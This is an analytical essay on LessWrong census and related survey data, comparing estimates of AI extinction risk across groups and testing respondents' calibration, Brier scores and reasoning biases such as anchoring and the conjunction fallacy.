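Polls of the public rarely ask for probabilities. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults about AI's effects on society and on human abilities. About half expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% to 20%, depending on the skill, weren't sure what its effect would be. Unlike most respondents in the other surveys, these people didn't volunteer because the subject interested them. Their answers show widespread unease about AI, but expecting it to make people less creative doesn't imply expecting it to kill anyone.

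### What happened at a talk at Harvard

An event in March 2026 shows how much the audience and setting can affect such numbers. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

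The main question put to a Harvard audience before and after a talk came from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The question was about the chance of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 machine-learning researchers who answered it in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience gave a median of 50% before the talk and 70% afterwards.

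The Harvard version of the question was slightly different. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would go "largely unimpeded", which rules out government intervention, and they chose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank. The medians of 50% and 70% are the midpoints of the ranges 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median respondent's estimate could have risen from just 59% to 61% and produced the same result. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

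People who already knew the arguments changed their estimates least. Of the 15 who had heard "a little" about them, nine gave a higher estimate after the event and none gave a lower one. Of the 32 who had heard "a great deal", seven raised their estimate and one lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The average LessWrong respondent has been in the community for more than six years, so another talk would probably change their estimate very little.

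This audience and the researchers already differed greatly before Soares spoke. A second question allows a better comparison because several surveys used the same wording. Respondents said whether they agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

| Group | Date | People | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
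| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| Harvard audience, after the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

The talk raised agreement by three points, but the audience's agreement was already more than 50 points higher than that of the university's undergraduates. Some of that gap could reflect two years of AI progress, and only four people in the audience were undergraduates. Even so, the audience's high agreement seems to be due far more to who attended than to the talk. Agreement with this statement, including that of 70% of voters, is also a poor measure of alarm, because a person who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably agree.

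Before the talk, people who had heard more about AI risk gave no higher estimates than newcomers, unlike in the survey of 111 experts. Newcomers who weren't already worried had little reason to come, which may have hidden a link between familiarity and higher estimates. LessWrong could also attract people who are already worried, so it is hard to tell from its users whether reading about AI risk makes people more afraid of it.

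### How much of the gap is wording?

The main probability questions differ in what they count, what causes it and when it has to happen.

| Group and year | Event | Cause | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2024 | More than 90% of humanity killed | Any | 2100 | 30% |
| Blog readers, 2022 | Humanity destroyed | AI | 2100 | – |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2022 | Extremely bad long-run effect | AI | None | 5% |
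| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | AI | None | 5% |
| AI risk researchers, 2021 | Future far less valuable than it could have been | Too little technical safety research | None | 20% |
| AI risk researchers, 2021 | Future far less valuable than it could have been | AI not doing what its deployers intended | None | 30% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | 25% |
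| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies are unimpeded | AI | None | 40–60% |

(A dash marks a missing figure.)

The same person could give very different answers to these questions without being inconsistent. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that if AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction within the next 300 years. Someone who accepts this and puts the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 20% (an invented figure) should answer at least 20% to a question about extinction or disempowerment, but only about 5% to one about extinction from such a takeover, and less if the extinction has to happen by 2100. Their answer to the census question would also depend on how many people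 they expect a takeover to kill, and would have to include the risk from pandemics and nuclear war.

In one study, much of the disagreement between people worried about AI and sceptics was about how soon things could go badly wrong. The study brought the two groups together to look for the source of their disagreement. Neither persuaded the other, and they remained about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms from AI, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

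Differences in wording can't explain the whole gap between the safety leaders and the superforecasters, so the two groups do disagree. Dividing the safety leaders' 25% by four, based on Greenblatt's guess, converts it from a takeover estimate to an extinction estimate of about 6%, which is still 16 times the superforecasters' figure. This calculation is rough because the 25% also includes other causes, but those would have to account for nearly all of it to explain the gap.

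The comparison between LessWrong respondents and machine-learning researchers is less certain. The typical respondent's 30% covers catastrophes of every kind, including pandemics and war, so it would be compatible with the researchers' 5% for AI if AI accounted for a sixth of the total. That would have been believable for many respondents in 2012, when more of them named engineered pandemics than AI as the most likely catastrophe. It would be more surprising now that they expect the singularity decades sooner. The researchers were also asked a broader question, which had no deadline and counted disempowerment that left most people alive. LessWrong respondents might give a higher number for AI on that question than their census answers imply. They are probably more worried about AI than the researchers are, but the census can't show by how much.

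## Are respondents well calibrated?

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Surveys can test this with questions that have known answers, but nobody can check yet whether a respondent's 30% estimate of the risk of global catastrophe is right.

Suppose someone answers ten trivia questions. They are 90% sure of four answers, 70% sure of three and 50% sure of the other three. They should expect to get

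4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.5 = 7.2

answers right. If they get only three right, they were probably overconfident, and if they get all ten, they were probably underconfident. Anything from five to nine is unremarkable, because a perfectly calibrated person would land in that range about 95 times in 100. Ten questions are therefore enough to expose gross errors but not small ones.

Calibration is also different from knowledge. Someone who guesses on every true-or-false question, gives 50% confidence each time and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers.

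### One guess a year

The recent censuses test calibration with one main question. Respondents guess a quantity without looking it up, then give the probability that their guess is within 10% of the true value. If the group is well calibrated, the average of those probabilities should match the share of people who were right.

| Census | Quantity | True value | Median guess | Within 10% | Mean confidence |
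|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Canada's population in 1970 (millions) | 21 | 20.5 | – | 26.5% |
| 2023 | Weight of the Mars rover Opportunity (kg) | 185 | 300 | 12% | 22.4% |
| 2024 | Railway stations in greater Tokyo | 882 | 200 | 0% | 19.7% |

(A dash marks a missing figure.)

The 2022 result can't show whether respondents were well calibrated, because Screwtape published the quartiles of the guesses but not the share of respondents who were right. The quartiles show only that at least half were wrong. Screwtape set the question fifty years in the past so that Canadians would have no great advantage. This worked, as *2022 Survey Results* reports that only one Canadian got it right, with 25% confidence.

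In 2023, 54 people correctly answered the question about the rover's mass, about half as many as the group's confidence implied. Screwtape didn't intend it as a trick question, but some of the others may have been thinking of the whole spacecraft, which weighed 1,063 kg at launch. More than a quarter of respondents guessed 1,000 kg or more.

The 2024 result looks much worse. If the 240 people who gave a probability had been well calibrated, about 47 of them would have been right, but none were. If errors were independent, the chance of 240 well-calibrated respondents all being wrong would be less than one in a billion billion.

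But the errors weren't independent. Everyone was guessing about the same city, most people pictured a much smaller network, and anyone who misjudged which stations count as "greater Tokyo" probably made the same error as many others. Screwtape later concluded that the definition was too ambiguous and that another question would have been better. The result was also sensitive to the exact answer. If the true number had been 910 instead of 882, every guess of exactly 1,000 would have counted as right.

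A commenter on *2012 Survey Results* had already pointed out that a calibration test samples questions as well as people, so a test with one question has a sample of one, however many people answer it. Respondents will seem overconfident if the question is harder than it looks, and underconfident if it is easier. Suppose the typical question is 12 points harder or easier than it looks (an invented figure). Even with thousands of respondents, a one-question test would have a margin of error of about 24 points either way. Ten questions would reduce the margin to about 7 points, and a hundred to about 2.

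The 10% rule also causes problems when the answer is a year. The 2025 census asked for one, and a respondent objected that 10% of a date makes no sense as a measure of error. Under this rule, a guess about an event in 1776 is right if it falls anywhere between about 1600 and 1950, while a guess about something in the year 100 has to be within a decade. Respondents who noticed this could have been almost certain of being right about any modern event, while those who didn't would look underconfident only because they had misjudged how wide the accepted range was.

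### The ten questions of 2014

The 2014 census is the best test of calibration in the series because Alexander asked ten questions, on topics ranging from the largest bone in the body to the best-selling computer game. Respondents answered each one and gave a probability that their answer was correct.

Alexander then drew a calibration curve for each question by grouping the answers by stated confidence and plotting the share in each group that were right. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line. In *2014 Survey Results*, he judged that respondents were "horrendously underconfident" on the easy questions and just as badly overconfident on the hard ones. On the computer game question (the answer was Minecraft), people who were 50% sure were right 13% of the time, and people who were 100% sure were right 44%. He also found that calibration had no relation to IQ, SAT scores or karma,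 and that veterans of the site did no better than newcomers. Since a little training can make people very well calibrated, he took the result as a sign that most members were neglecting the basics.

Another user reanalysed the answers of 1,141 people and judged their calibration less harshly. On average they expected to get 4.79 questions right and got 4.40, so they were overconfident by about four percentage points per question. The size and direction of the error varied widely between questions.

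| Question | Mean confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Which planet has the highest density? | 35% | 18% |
| What is the best-selling computer game? | 22% | 7% |
| What state was President Obama born in? | 71% | 82% |
| Which Norse god was called the All-Father? | 75% | 87% |

Respondents looked overconfident by 17 points when Alexander asked about planets and underconfident by 12 when he asked about Norse gods. The 2023 gap of about 11 points on the rover is well within this range, so it isn't evidence that calibration worsened since 2014.

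The two analyses differ so much partly because Alexander judged each question separately. Even a perfectly calibrated person will look overconfident on the questions that turn out to be hard and underconfident on the ones that turn out to be easy. Someone who gives ten answers with 50% confidence and gets five right is well calibrated, but an analyst who looks only at the five wrong answers will conclude that they were overconfident. Sorting questions by how many people got them right creates a weaker form of the same bias.

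That defence doesn't apply to people who said they were 100% sure. A calibrated person who claims certainty should be right every time, however hard the question. Of the "certain" answers about the computer game, 56% were wrong, which shows real overconfidence.

The reanalysis also fitted a straight line to all 11,410 answers. Its slope was 0.91, meaning that when respondents were ten points more confident, they were right 9.1 points more often. The line implies noticeable but not severe overconfidence, with people who said 50% being right about 46% of the time and people who said 100% about 91%.

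The same user compared groups of respondents.

| Group | People | Expected right | Actually right | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,141 | 4.79 | 4.40 | 0.91 |
| Had read the Sequences | 357 | 4.69 | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| Karma of 1,000 or more | 127 | 4.98 | 4.83 | 0.92 |
| Had attended a CFAR workshop | 91 | 4.42 | 4.27 | 0.96 |
| High test scores | 260 | 5.14 | 4.99 | 0.93 |

All of these groups were less overconfident than respondents as a whole, which seems to contradict Alexander's finding about veterans. But the differences are small. A combined measure of ties to the community had a correlation of −0.085 with overconfidence. With more than 1,000 people, that is unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation between respondents. The correlation could also come from who joins and stays, since people with high test scores were less overconfident too. People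 who had been to a CFAR workshop got slightly fewer questions right than average, but they were less overconfident because they expected to get fewer right.

Some of the apparent miscalibration came from how answers were entered and marked rather than from poor judgement. One commenter who scored the answers by a different method found that the person with the worst score had got nine of the ten questions right, but had apparently given their confidence in fractions instead of percentages. Another person had typed probabilities into the answer boxes, so their answer for the location of the Battle of Trafalgar was recorded as "100", with 100% confidence. The marking also counted misspellings such as "Oden" as wrong. Mistakes like these led Alexander to report a false link between calibration and belief in the many-worlds interpretation. He deleted the finding as an artefact after the commenter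 found that the link reversed when the 30 lowest scorers were dropped.

The 2016 survey also included calibration questions. Namespace, who wrote them, wanted questions that people could attempt using ordinary experience and school science, by breaking a quantity into parts and estimating each part. The questions were meant to get steadily harder, and some tested whether people understood probability at all. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, however, namespace spent many hours trying to get the answers into a readable format, then gave up and left the analysis to another user.

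### Brier scores

The Brier score is a common way to summarise performance across forecasts of different events. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

For example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, a 30% chance that a train will be late and a 60% chance that a friend will visit. It rains, the train is on time and the friend stays at home. The score is

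((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.163

Someone who answers 50% every time scores exactly 0.25, whatever happens.

Screwtape used this method on six questions from the 2023 census. Four were forecasts of events in 2024, one was the rover question, and one asked about the respondent's own IQ. Only 80 people, all willing to report an IQ, had answered all six. Their average score was 0.213. At least three quarters of them did better than 0.25, but that is easy to do. For instance, anyone who got the rover question wrong after giving themselves a 10% chance of being right scored 0.01 on it.

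The 39 people who had been in the community for more than five years averaged 0.202, the best result for any group Screwtape tried. The average for the other 41 follows from the overall figure:

(80 × 0.2129 − 39 × 0.2017) / 41 = 0.224

The gap between the two groups is 0.022, with a margin of error of about 0.032. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in nearly one in five comparisons. The margin accounts only for chance in who answered, not in which questions were asked. With six questions, long-standing members could have come out ahead by being more sceptical about a single event.

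Reading the Sequences made no visible difference. The 35 people who had read all or nearly all of them had an average score of 0.212, and the other 45 averaged 0.214. The person with the best score (0.088) had read less than a quarter of the Sequences and had been in the community for less than two years, while the person with the worst (0.443) had read all or nearly all of them. Screwtape didn't trust any of these differences.

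Screwtape also didn't know whether 0.213 was good, and wished that a forecasting site would publish what "normal" calibration looks like. A reader replied that there is no such thing, because the score depends on the questions. The algebra supports this. If an event really has a chance q of happening and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the penalty for giving the wrong probability, and a perfect forecaster reduces it to zero. The second part is unavoidable, and is 0.25 for a coin toss but only about 0.01 for an event that is 99% certain. A score of 0.2 would therefore be excellent for coin tosses but terrible for events that are 99% certain.

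The reader suggested comparing groups by the probability each had given to what happened. If one group gave 60% to the eventual outcome and another gave 50%, the evidence favours trusting the first by 1.2 to 1. After six independent questions like that, the ratio would be about 3 to 1. This method shows which group to listen to, and by how much, but it requires a second group. Screwtape was tempted to pay online workers to answer the same questions, which would provide one.

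### Forecasts that have come due

The deadlines for all four 2023 forecasts have passed. The table gives the average forecast, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the Brier score of the average forecast.

| Forecast | Mean | Middle half | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5 by the end of 2024 | 56% | 40–75% | No | 0.31 |
| The Dow Jones index is higher on 1 July 2024 than on 1 December 2023 | 67.5% | 60–75% | Yes | 0.11 |
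| By May 2024, a model as capable as GPT-4 makes things up no more often than human experts | 27.8% | 10–40% | No | 0.08 |
| Hamas still rules Gaza by 1 June 2024 | 38.1% | 20–60% | Probably no | 0.15 |

The fourth outcome is debatable. The census counted Hamas as ruling only if it was "operating freely to supply public services and collect taxes". Hamas could hardly do that in the middle of a war, but it had not lost all control either.

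The average score is 0.16, or 0.22 if Hamas counts as still ruling. If each event had been as likely as the average respondent thought, the expected score would have been about 0.23. The group therefore did at least as well as a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities would expect to, though this is based on only four questions. Individuals did worse on average than the group's average forecast, as always happens under this scoring rule unless everyone agrees. On the GPT-5 question, individual scores averaged about 0.38, compared with 0.31 for the average forecast.

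The GPT-5 forecast was the group's only clear miss. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, more than seven months after the deadline. An event with a 56% chance fails to happen 44% of the time, so the miss doesn't show that 56% was a bad estimate. It counts more against the estimates of 75% or higher, which at least a quarter of respondents gave. The miss is weak evidence that respondents expect AI to advance too quickly, because the question was about a product's name as much as its abilities, and OpenAI released other new models in 2024 without calling any of them GPT-5. Screwtape noticed that respondents were also more optimistic than the prediction market Manifold about models no longer making things up, which may be another sign that they expect progress too soon.

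The 2024 census included forecasts about American tariffs and federal spending cuts, mainly to test for a reasoning error. Respondents gave an average chance of 36.4% to the tariffs and 23.1% to the cuts. The United States did impose broad new tariffs in 2025, and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, fell far short of its early targets. If the tariff question is therefore counted as yes and the spending question as no, the average forecasts score 0.40 and 0.05. These scores are provisional because the published results give only short labels for the questions, and whether a tariff forecast came true can depend on the rate, countries and date it specifies.

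### Guessing one's own IQ rank

Each recent census has also asked people who reported an IQ to estimate the probability that their score is higher than those of more than half of the respondents. The average answer was 51.4% in 2022, 47.3% in 2023 and 54.2% in 2024. About half of the people who report a score must be above the median, or slightly fewer if several have the median score, so a well-calibrated group should average about 50%. All three results are within sampling error of that.

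This is mildly impressive, because people often rate themselves above average on traits they value, and these respondents evidently value intelligence. But a group can average 50% without any of its members knowing where they stand. Everyone could answer 50%, or the half below the median could answer 90% and the half above it 10%. A proper test would check whether about three quarters of the people who answered 75% were above the median.

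People who had read earlier results could also have answered with much more confidence. The median reported IQ was 139 in the 2022 census and 135 in the next two, so anyone with a score of 150 could be nearly certain they were in the top half of those who reported one. In 2024, though, half of the probabilities given were between 40% and 74%.

The comparison group in the question is "survey respondents", which includes the many who don't report an IQ. If they tend to have lower scores, well over half of the people who answer this question are above the true median, and an average of 50% is too low.

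## Do experienced members make fewer reasoning errors?

A well-calibrated person can still hold contradictory beliefs or let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. Several of the surveys included questions designed to detect such errors, and analysts have used the answers to see whether people with more experience of the community make fewer of them.

### Experiments hidden in a questionnaire

Some reasoning errors show up in a single answer because the question has a correct solution, but others show up only when answers are compared. If someone guesses that a tree is 500 feet tall, nobody can tell from that answer alone whether a large number earlier on the page influenced the guess. An experimenter therefore gives people different versions of the question and compares the average answers. The experimenter should assign the versions by something unrelated to the topic, such as whether a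 person was born on an odd or even day of the month. The groups will then differ only by chance, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

This kind of test avoids much of the census's selection bias because both groups consist of the same sort of volunteers. It can fairly show whether respondents make an error, but not whether all LessWrong users do. Comparing long-standing members with newcomers brings selection bias back, because people choose whether to stay.

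### The five questions of 2012

CFAR put five questions from research on biases into the 2012 survey, and 1,101 people answered at least one. A user called Unnamed published the analysis that December in a post LessWrong's index lists as *Participation in the LW Community Associated with Less Bias*.

Unnamed measured involvement by combining answers to five questions: how people used the forum (from reading without an account to writing major posts), how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been in the community, how much karma they had and whether they went to meetups. The table compares the most and least involved thirds of respondents. The first four rows show the share who gave the answer that suggests less bias. The last row shows the strength of a bias, so lower is better.

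| Question | Published studies | All respondents | Least involved third | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is looking at whom | 13% | 46% | 31% | 58% |
| Money now or later | about 47% | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| Two hospitals | 22% | 84% | 75% | 93% |
| Migraine drugs | – | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Height of a redwood (US only) | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

In the first question, Jack is married and is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say there isn't enough information, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Among survey respondents, 46% answered correctly, compared with 13% of students at a Canadian university.

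The second question offered $55 today or $75 in 60 days. Waiting earns 36% in two months, so few people have a good reason to take the money now. Nearly all respondents chose to wait, so the answers of more and less involved members could differ only slightly.

The third question comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. One hospital has about 45 births a day and another about 15. Which has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies are girls? The answer is the smaller hospital, because percentages vary more from day to day when there are fewer births. It would have about 55 such days a year, and the larger one about 25.

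The drug question was meant to test the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. A patient has 100 migraines a year. Drug A prevents 70 of them for $350, drug B prevents 50 for $100, and drug C prevents 40 for $100. C is the decoy for B, so Unnamed expected people who were more biased to choose B. A proper test would have shown half of the respondents only A and B, but everyone saw all three. Respondents could also have chosen A after calculating that it prevents 20 more migraines than B for an extra $250, or $12.50 for each three-hour migraine. The more involved respondents may have been more inclined to do this calculation.

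The redwood question was the only true experiment of the five. Respondents got a random number from 0 to 999, said whether the world's tallest redwood was more or fewer feet tall than that, and then guessed its height. A random number shouldn't affect the guess, but people tend to stay close to a figure they have just considered, which psychologists call anchoring. In the original study, people given 180 feet guessed 282 on average, and people given 1,200 guessed 844. The strength of the effect is the change in the guesses divided by the change in the numbers:

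(844 − 282) / (1,200 − 180) = 0.55

For the 578 American respondents, the effect was 0.14, meaning that a random number that was 100 higher raised the average guess by 14 feet. The comparison with the original study favours the respondents, though, because that study didn't make clear that the numbers were arbitrary. In studies that showed people how the number was generated, the effect was about 0.3. One respondent also remembered reading ahead and realising what the number was for.

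Anchoring was no weaker among more involved members, and it was slightly stronger in the most involved third. But the difference between the thirds has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so only a very large advantage would have been detectable.

### What could explain the gaps?

The gaps on the first and third questions are far too large to be due to chance. Across the first four questions, people who had read nearly all of the Sequences gave the less biased answer 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had never heard of them.

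Intelligence explains little of this. When Unnamed adjusted for a combined measure of reported IQ and college entrance scores, the gap shrank from 27 points to 24 on the first question and from 18 to 16 on the hospital question. The adjustment was imperfect because those scores are imperfect. Unnamed also estimated that a respondent with an IQ of 100 would still have done better than the published samples. However, very few respondents report an IQ near 100, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond most of the data.

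Keen members might also have tried harder on an untimed survey. One user tested this by counting the questions each person had left blank. Those who got the first question right had skipped 16.7 questions on average, compared with 17.7 for those who got it wrong, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Familiarity with the questions is harder to rule out. Unnamed had favoured questions about biases that the forum hadn't discussed in detail, but one commenter thought the question about Jack and Anne had come up there before, and suggested adding a tick box for people who had already seen a problem. Regular readers would be more likely to recognise the puzzles, and could then answer correctly without being better at reasoning about new ones.

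Another commenter, who had met many LessWrong users, doubted that such puzzles measure anything important. The commenter found some of these users impressively rational in daily life, but said that about as many deceived themselves about their own lives. Those in the second group would probably still do very well on this test, the commenter thought, because they were good at not being obviously wrong.

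The discussion of the redwood question also produced a false discovery. A user noticed that taller respondents guessed lower heights for the tree, and that this correlation almost disappeared among people with high karma, so experience on the forum seemed to have cured a bias. The user Unnamed then traced the correlation to one person, who had entered a height of 13 centimetres and guessed that the tree was 10,000 feet tall.

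### A game for real money

Alexander's 2013 survey included a raffle in which each respondent chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting improved a person's own chance of winning, but the prize shrank as more people defected.

The choice is weak evidence of how well someone reasons, because people had different motives. In the comments on the *2013 Less Wrong Census/Survey* (2013), one respondent said they had defected out of generosity, assuming that CFAR was paying for the prize and could use the money better than a random winner. They promised to give CFAR anything they won. Other users persuaded them that this was a mistake, but they had already submitted the form. Someone else cooperated because they believed that people who thought like them would then do the same. The winner had let a random number generator decide, defected, and won $42.96.

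### Can two events be likelier than one?

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, because whenever both happen, each of them has happened. People often break this rule when an extra detail makes a better story, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In the classic example, Linda cares about racial equality and has protested against nuclear power. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is also a feminist than to be a bank teller.

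The 2023 census asked everyone for the probability of global warming, of a global catastrophe and of both together. The average answers were 90.9%, 57.6% and 53.2%, so the combination was correctly the lowest. But many people commented that they had spotted the test, which would have let them make their answers consistent. The two claims also don't form a natural story, so people had less reason to rate the combination too high. The misleading heading on the catastrophe question may have added to the confusion.

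Asking everyone all three questions has the advantage of revealing individual mistakes, since anyone who gives the combination a higher probability than one of its parts has made one. A split test can only compare averages. Screwtape noticed that such mistakes didn't look uncommon in the individual answers.

Screwtape used the 2024 forecasts about tariffs and federal spending cuts to test for the conjunction fallacy, splitting respondents by whether their birth dates were odd or even. One group forecast each event separately, averaging 36.4% for tariffs and 23.1% for cuts. The other group estimated the chance of both happening and averaged 25.9%. That is 2.8 points higher than the average for cuts alone, and Screwtape suspected that some people had committed the fallacy.

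The gap is too small to establish this. The standard deviation was 18.9 points for both questions, with 101 people answering about the cuts and 121 about the combination. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages, is

√(18.9² / 101 + 18.9² / 121) = 2.5 points

Even if the two groups really agreed, a gap of 2.8 points or more would occur by chance over a quarter of the time. The median was 20% for both questions.

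However, the test can also miss errors. An estimate of 23% for both events would have passed, but it would only make sense if tariffs were almost certain whenever the cuts happened. The first group gave tariffs a 36.4% chance. If the two policies were unrelated, the chance of both would be 0.364 × 0.231, or 8.4%. Some link is reasonable, since both depended on the same president. But even if the cuts raised the chance of tariffs to 60% (an invented figure), the chance of both would be only about 14%. Respondents therefore probably overestimated it. Asking a third group how likely tariffs would be if the cuts went ahead could have confirmed this.

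### Did the Sequences help?

Screwtape repeated the comparison for six groups that might be expected to reason better. One of them is the Guild of the Rose, a self-improvement group that runs workshops. The number of people in each group is in brackets, and a positive difference suggests the fallacy.

| Group | Cuts alone | Tariffs and cuts | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23.1% (101) | 25.9% (121) | +2.8 | 5.0 |
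| Read nearly all of the Sequences | 22.7% (45) | 19.1% (48) | −3.6 | 6.8 |
| More than five years in the community | 17.1% (38) | 22.2% (59) | +5.2 | 6.6 |
| Attend meetups regularly | 31.4% (15) | 20.1% (22) | −11.4 | 14 |
| Organise meetups regularly | 22.5% (4) | 11.3% (6) | −11.2 | 16 |
| Guild of the Rose members | 11.6% (5) | 5.2% (3) | −6.4 | 11 |
| Attended a full CFAR workshop | 13.6% (5) | 27.3% (10) | +13.7 | 16 |

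Every difference is smaller than its margin of error, and for the smallest groups the margins understate the uncertainty. Taken at face value, the table would mean that meetups make people less likely to commit the fallacy and CFAR workshops make them more likely to. Screwtape, whose job is to support meetups, was suspicious of results that implied people should attend and run more of them.

Screwtape tentatively concluded that readers of the Sequences avoided the error. The readers' estimate for the combination was 3.6 points below their estimate for the cuts, but the standard error is 3.5 points, so this result alone is weak evidence.

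Comparing the readers with everyone else is more informative. Readers and other respondents gave almost the same estimates when asked about the events separately. For the combination, the average among the other 73 people must have been

(121 × 25.9 − 48 × 19.1) / 73 = 30.4%

This is 6.9 points above the others' average of 23.5% for the cuts. The readers' difference is therefore about 10.5 points better than everyone else's, with a margin of error of 9.7 points. Chance would produce a contrast this large about once in 30 tries.

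Screwtape compared six groups, so the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is nearly one in five. The result would be decent evidence if Screwtape had set out to test only the Sequences, but Screwtape registered no predictions in advance and called the exercise a "fishing expedition". The result is a good reason to repeat the test, this time specifying the Sequences in advance.

Some respondents may have noticed the trick in this version too. The form used ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and one person noticed that chunks of the scrambled text repeated. Another suspected a trick but thought it involved small changes in wording. If Sequences readers were more alert to such tricks, they could have done better on this test without being less prone to the error elsewhere.

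### Trades that go in a circle

A Dutch book is a set of bets or trades that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone would happily swap two guitars for a lamp, two lamps for a chair and two chairs for a guitar. They could start with eight guitars, trade them for four lamps, then two chairs, and finish with one guitar. Each trade seems fair to them, but they lose seven guitars overall. Their exchange rates multiply to 8 around the circle, and the rates would have to multiply to 1 for them to be safe from this kind of loss.

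Screwtape scattered four valuations that formed such a circle through the 2024 census. Using the median answers shows how they connect:

1. Five extra IQ points are worth $20,000, so one point is worth $4,000.
2. Using language models for a year is worth losing 0.65 IQ points, or $2,600. That is about $217 a month.
3. A month of LessWrong is worth 0.9 times a month of language models, or $195.
4. A monthly subscription to LessWrong is worth $5.

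The third step gives LessWrong a value 39 times the price in the fourth. Screwtape did the same calculation for each of the 73 people who answered all four questions with a number. Consistent answers would give a factor of 1. The median was 33, the middle half ran from 8 to 167, and the factor closest to 1 was 1.33. One respondent noticed the problem at the last question and said their earlier answers had been wildly inconsistent.

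Because errors multiply around a circle, a factor of 33 can come from four answers that are each wrong by a factor of only 2.4 in the same direction.

Some of the inconsistency may be rational. The value of one more unit of something usually depends on how much of it a person already has, and the questions mixed gains with losses. One respondent would pay a lot for extra IQ because it might let them contribute to AI alignment research, but losing some would bother them much less because they thought their contribution was already negligible. For this person, a point gained and a point lost have different values, so multiplying them together is a mistake. Screwtape accepted the objection but didn't think it was fatal, because people can name a reasonable price for an apple even though they wouldn't pay the same for their hundredth.

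The wording also varied across questions, which covered what respondents would pay, what a subscription would be worth, and how valuable they found one website relative to another. A person can get great value from a free forum and still name a normal subscription price. One respondent put LessWrong at 100 times the value of language models but said they wouldn't pay 100 times as much for it. Nobody can buy or sell IQ points, so no trader could exploit these answers.

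| Group | People | Median factor | Mean factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 73 | 33.3 | 2,992 |
| Read nearly all of the Sequences | 36 | 38.3 | 5,744 |
| More than five years in the community | 36 | 20.8 | 5,619 |
| Attend meetups regularly | 17 | 41.7 | 2,001 |
| Organise meetups regularly | 7 | 41.7 | 385 |
| Attended a full CFAR workshop | 8 | 19.8 | 20,888 |
| Guild of the Rose members | 2 | 19.1 | 19 |

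Screwtape had expected CFAR's graduates to do best, partly because its Units of Exchange class teaches a similar skill, but thought the Guild and the meetup organisers did well instead. The organisers did well only by the mean, which a few huge factors dominate. By the median, they did slightly worse than respondents as a whole, and the CFAR graduates did better than everyone except the two Guild members. With groups this small, neither ranking means much. The Sequences readers, who did best on the conjunction test, had no advantage here.

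A reader suggested removing the outliers, but Screwtape kept them because someone with bizarre values can still be consistent. For the 2025 census, Screwtape wrote a new circle of questions with matching wording, using sports cars, months of holiday and human lives. When respondents asked which sports car was meant, Screwtape replied that it didn't matter, as long as each person imagined the same one throughout.

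### Training or selection?

People who already reason well may be more likely to enjoy LessWrong, finish the Sequences and stay for years, so even a large and reliable difference in reasoning errors between experienced members and newcomers wouldn't show that the community improves reasoning.

In the 2012 survey, 31% of the least involved third solved the problem about Jack and Anne, compared with 58% of the most involved third. If involvement teaches people nothing, the odds of being in the most involved third rather than the least involved would have to be about three times as high for people who can solve the problem as for those who can't. For the hospital question, they would have to be 4.4 times as high. Selection that strong is plausible on a forum devoted to this kind of problem, but a mixture of selection and learning is even more plausible.

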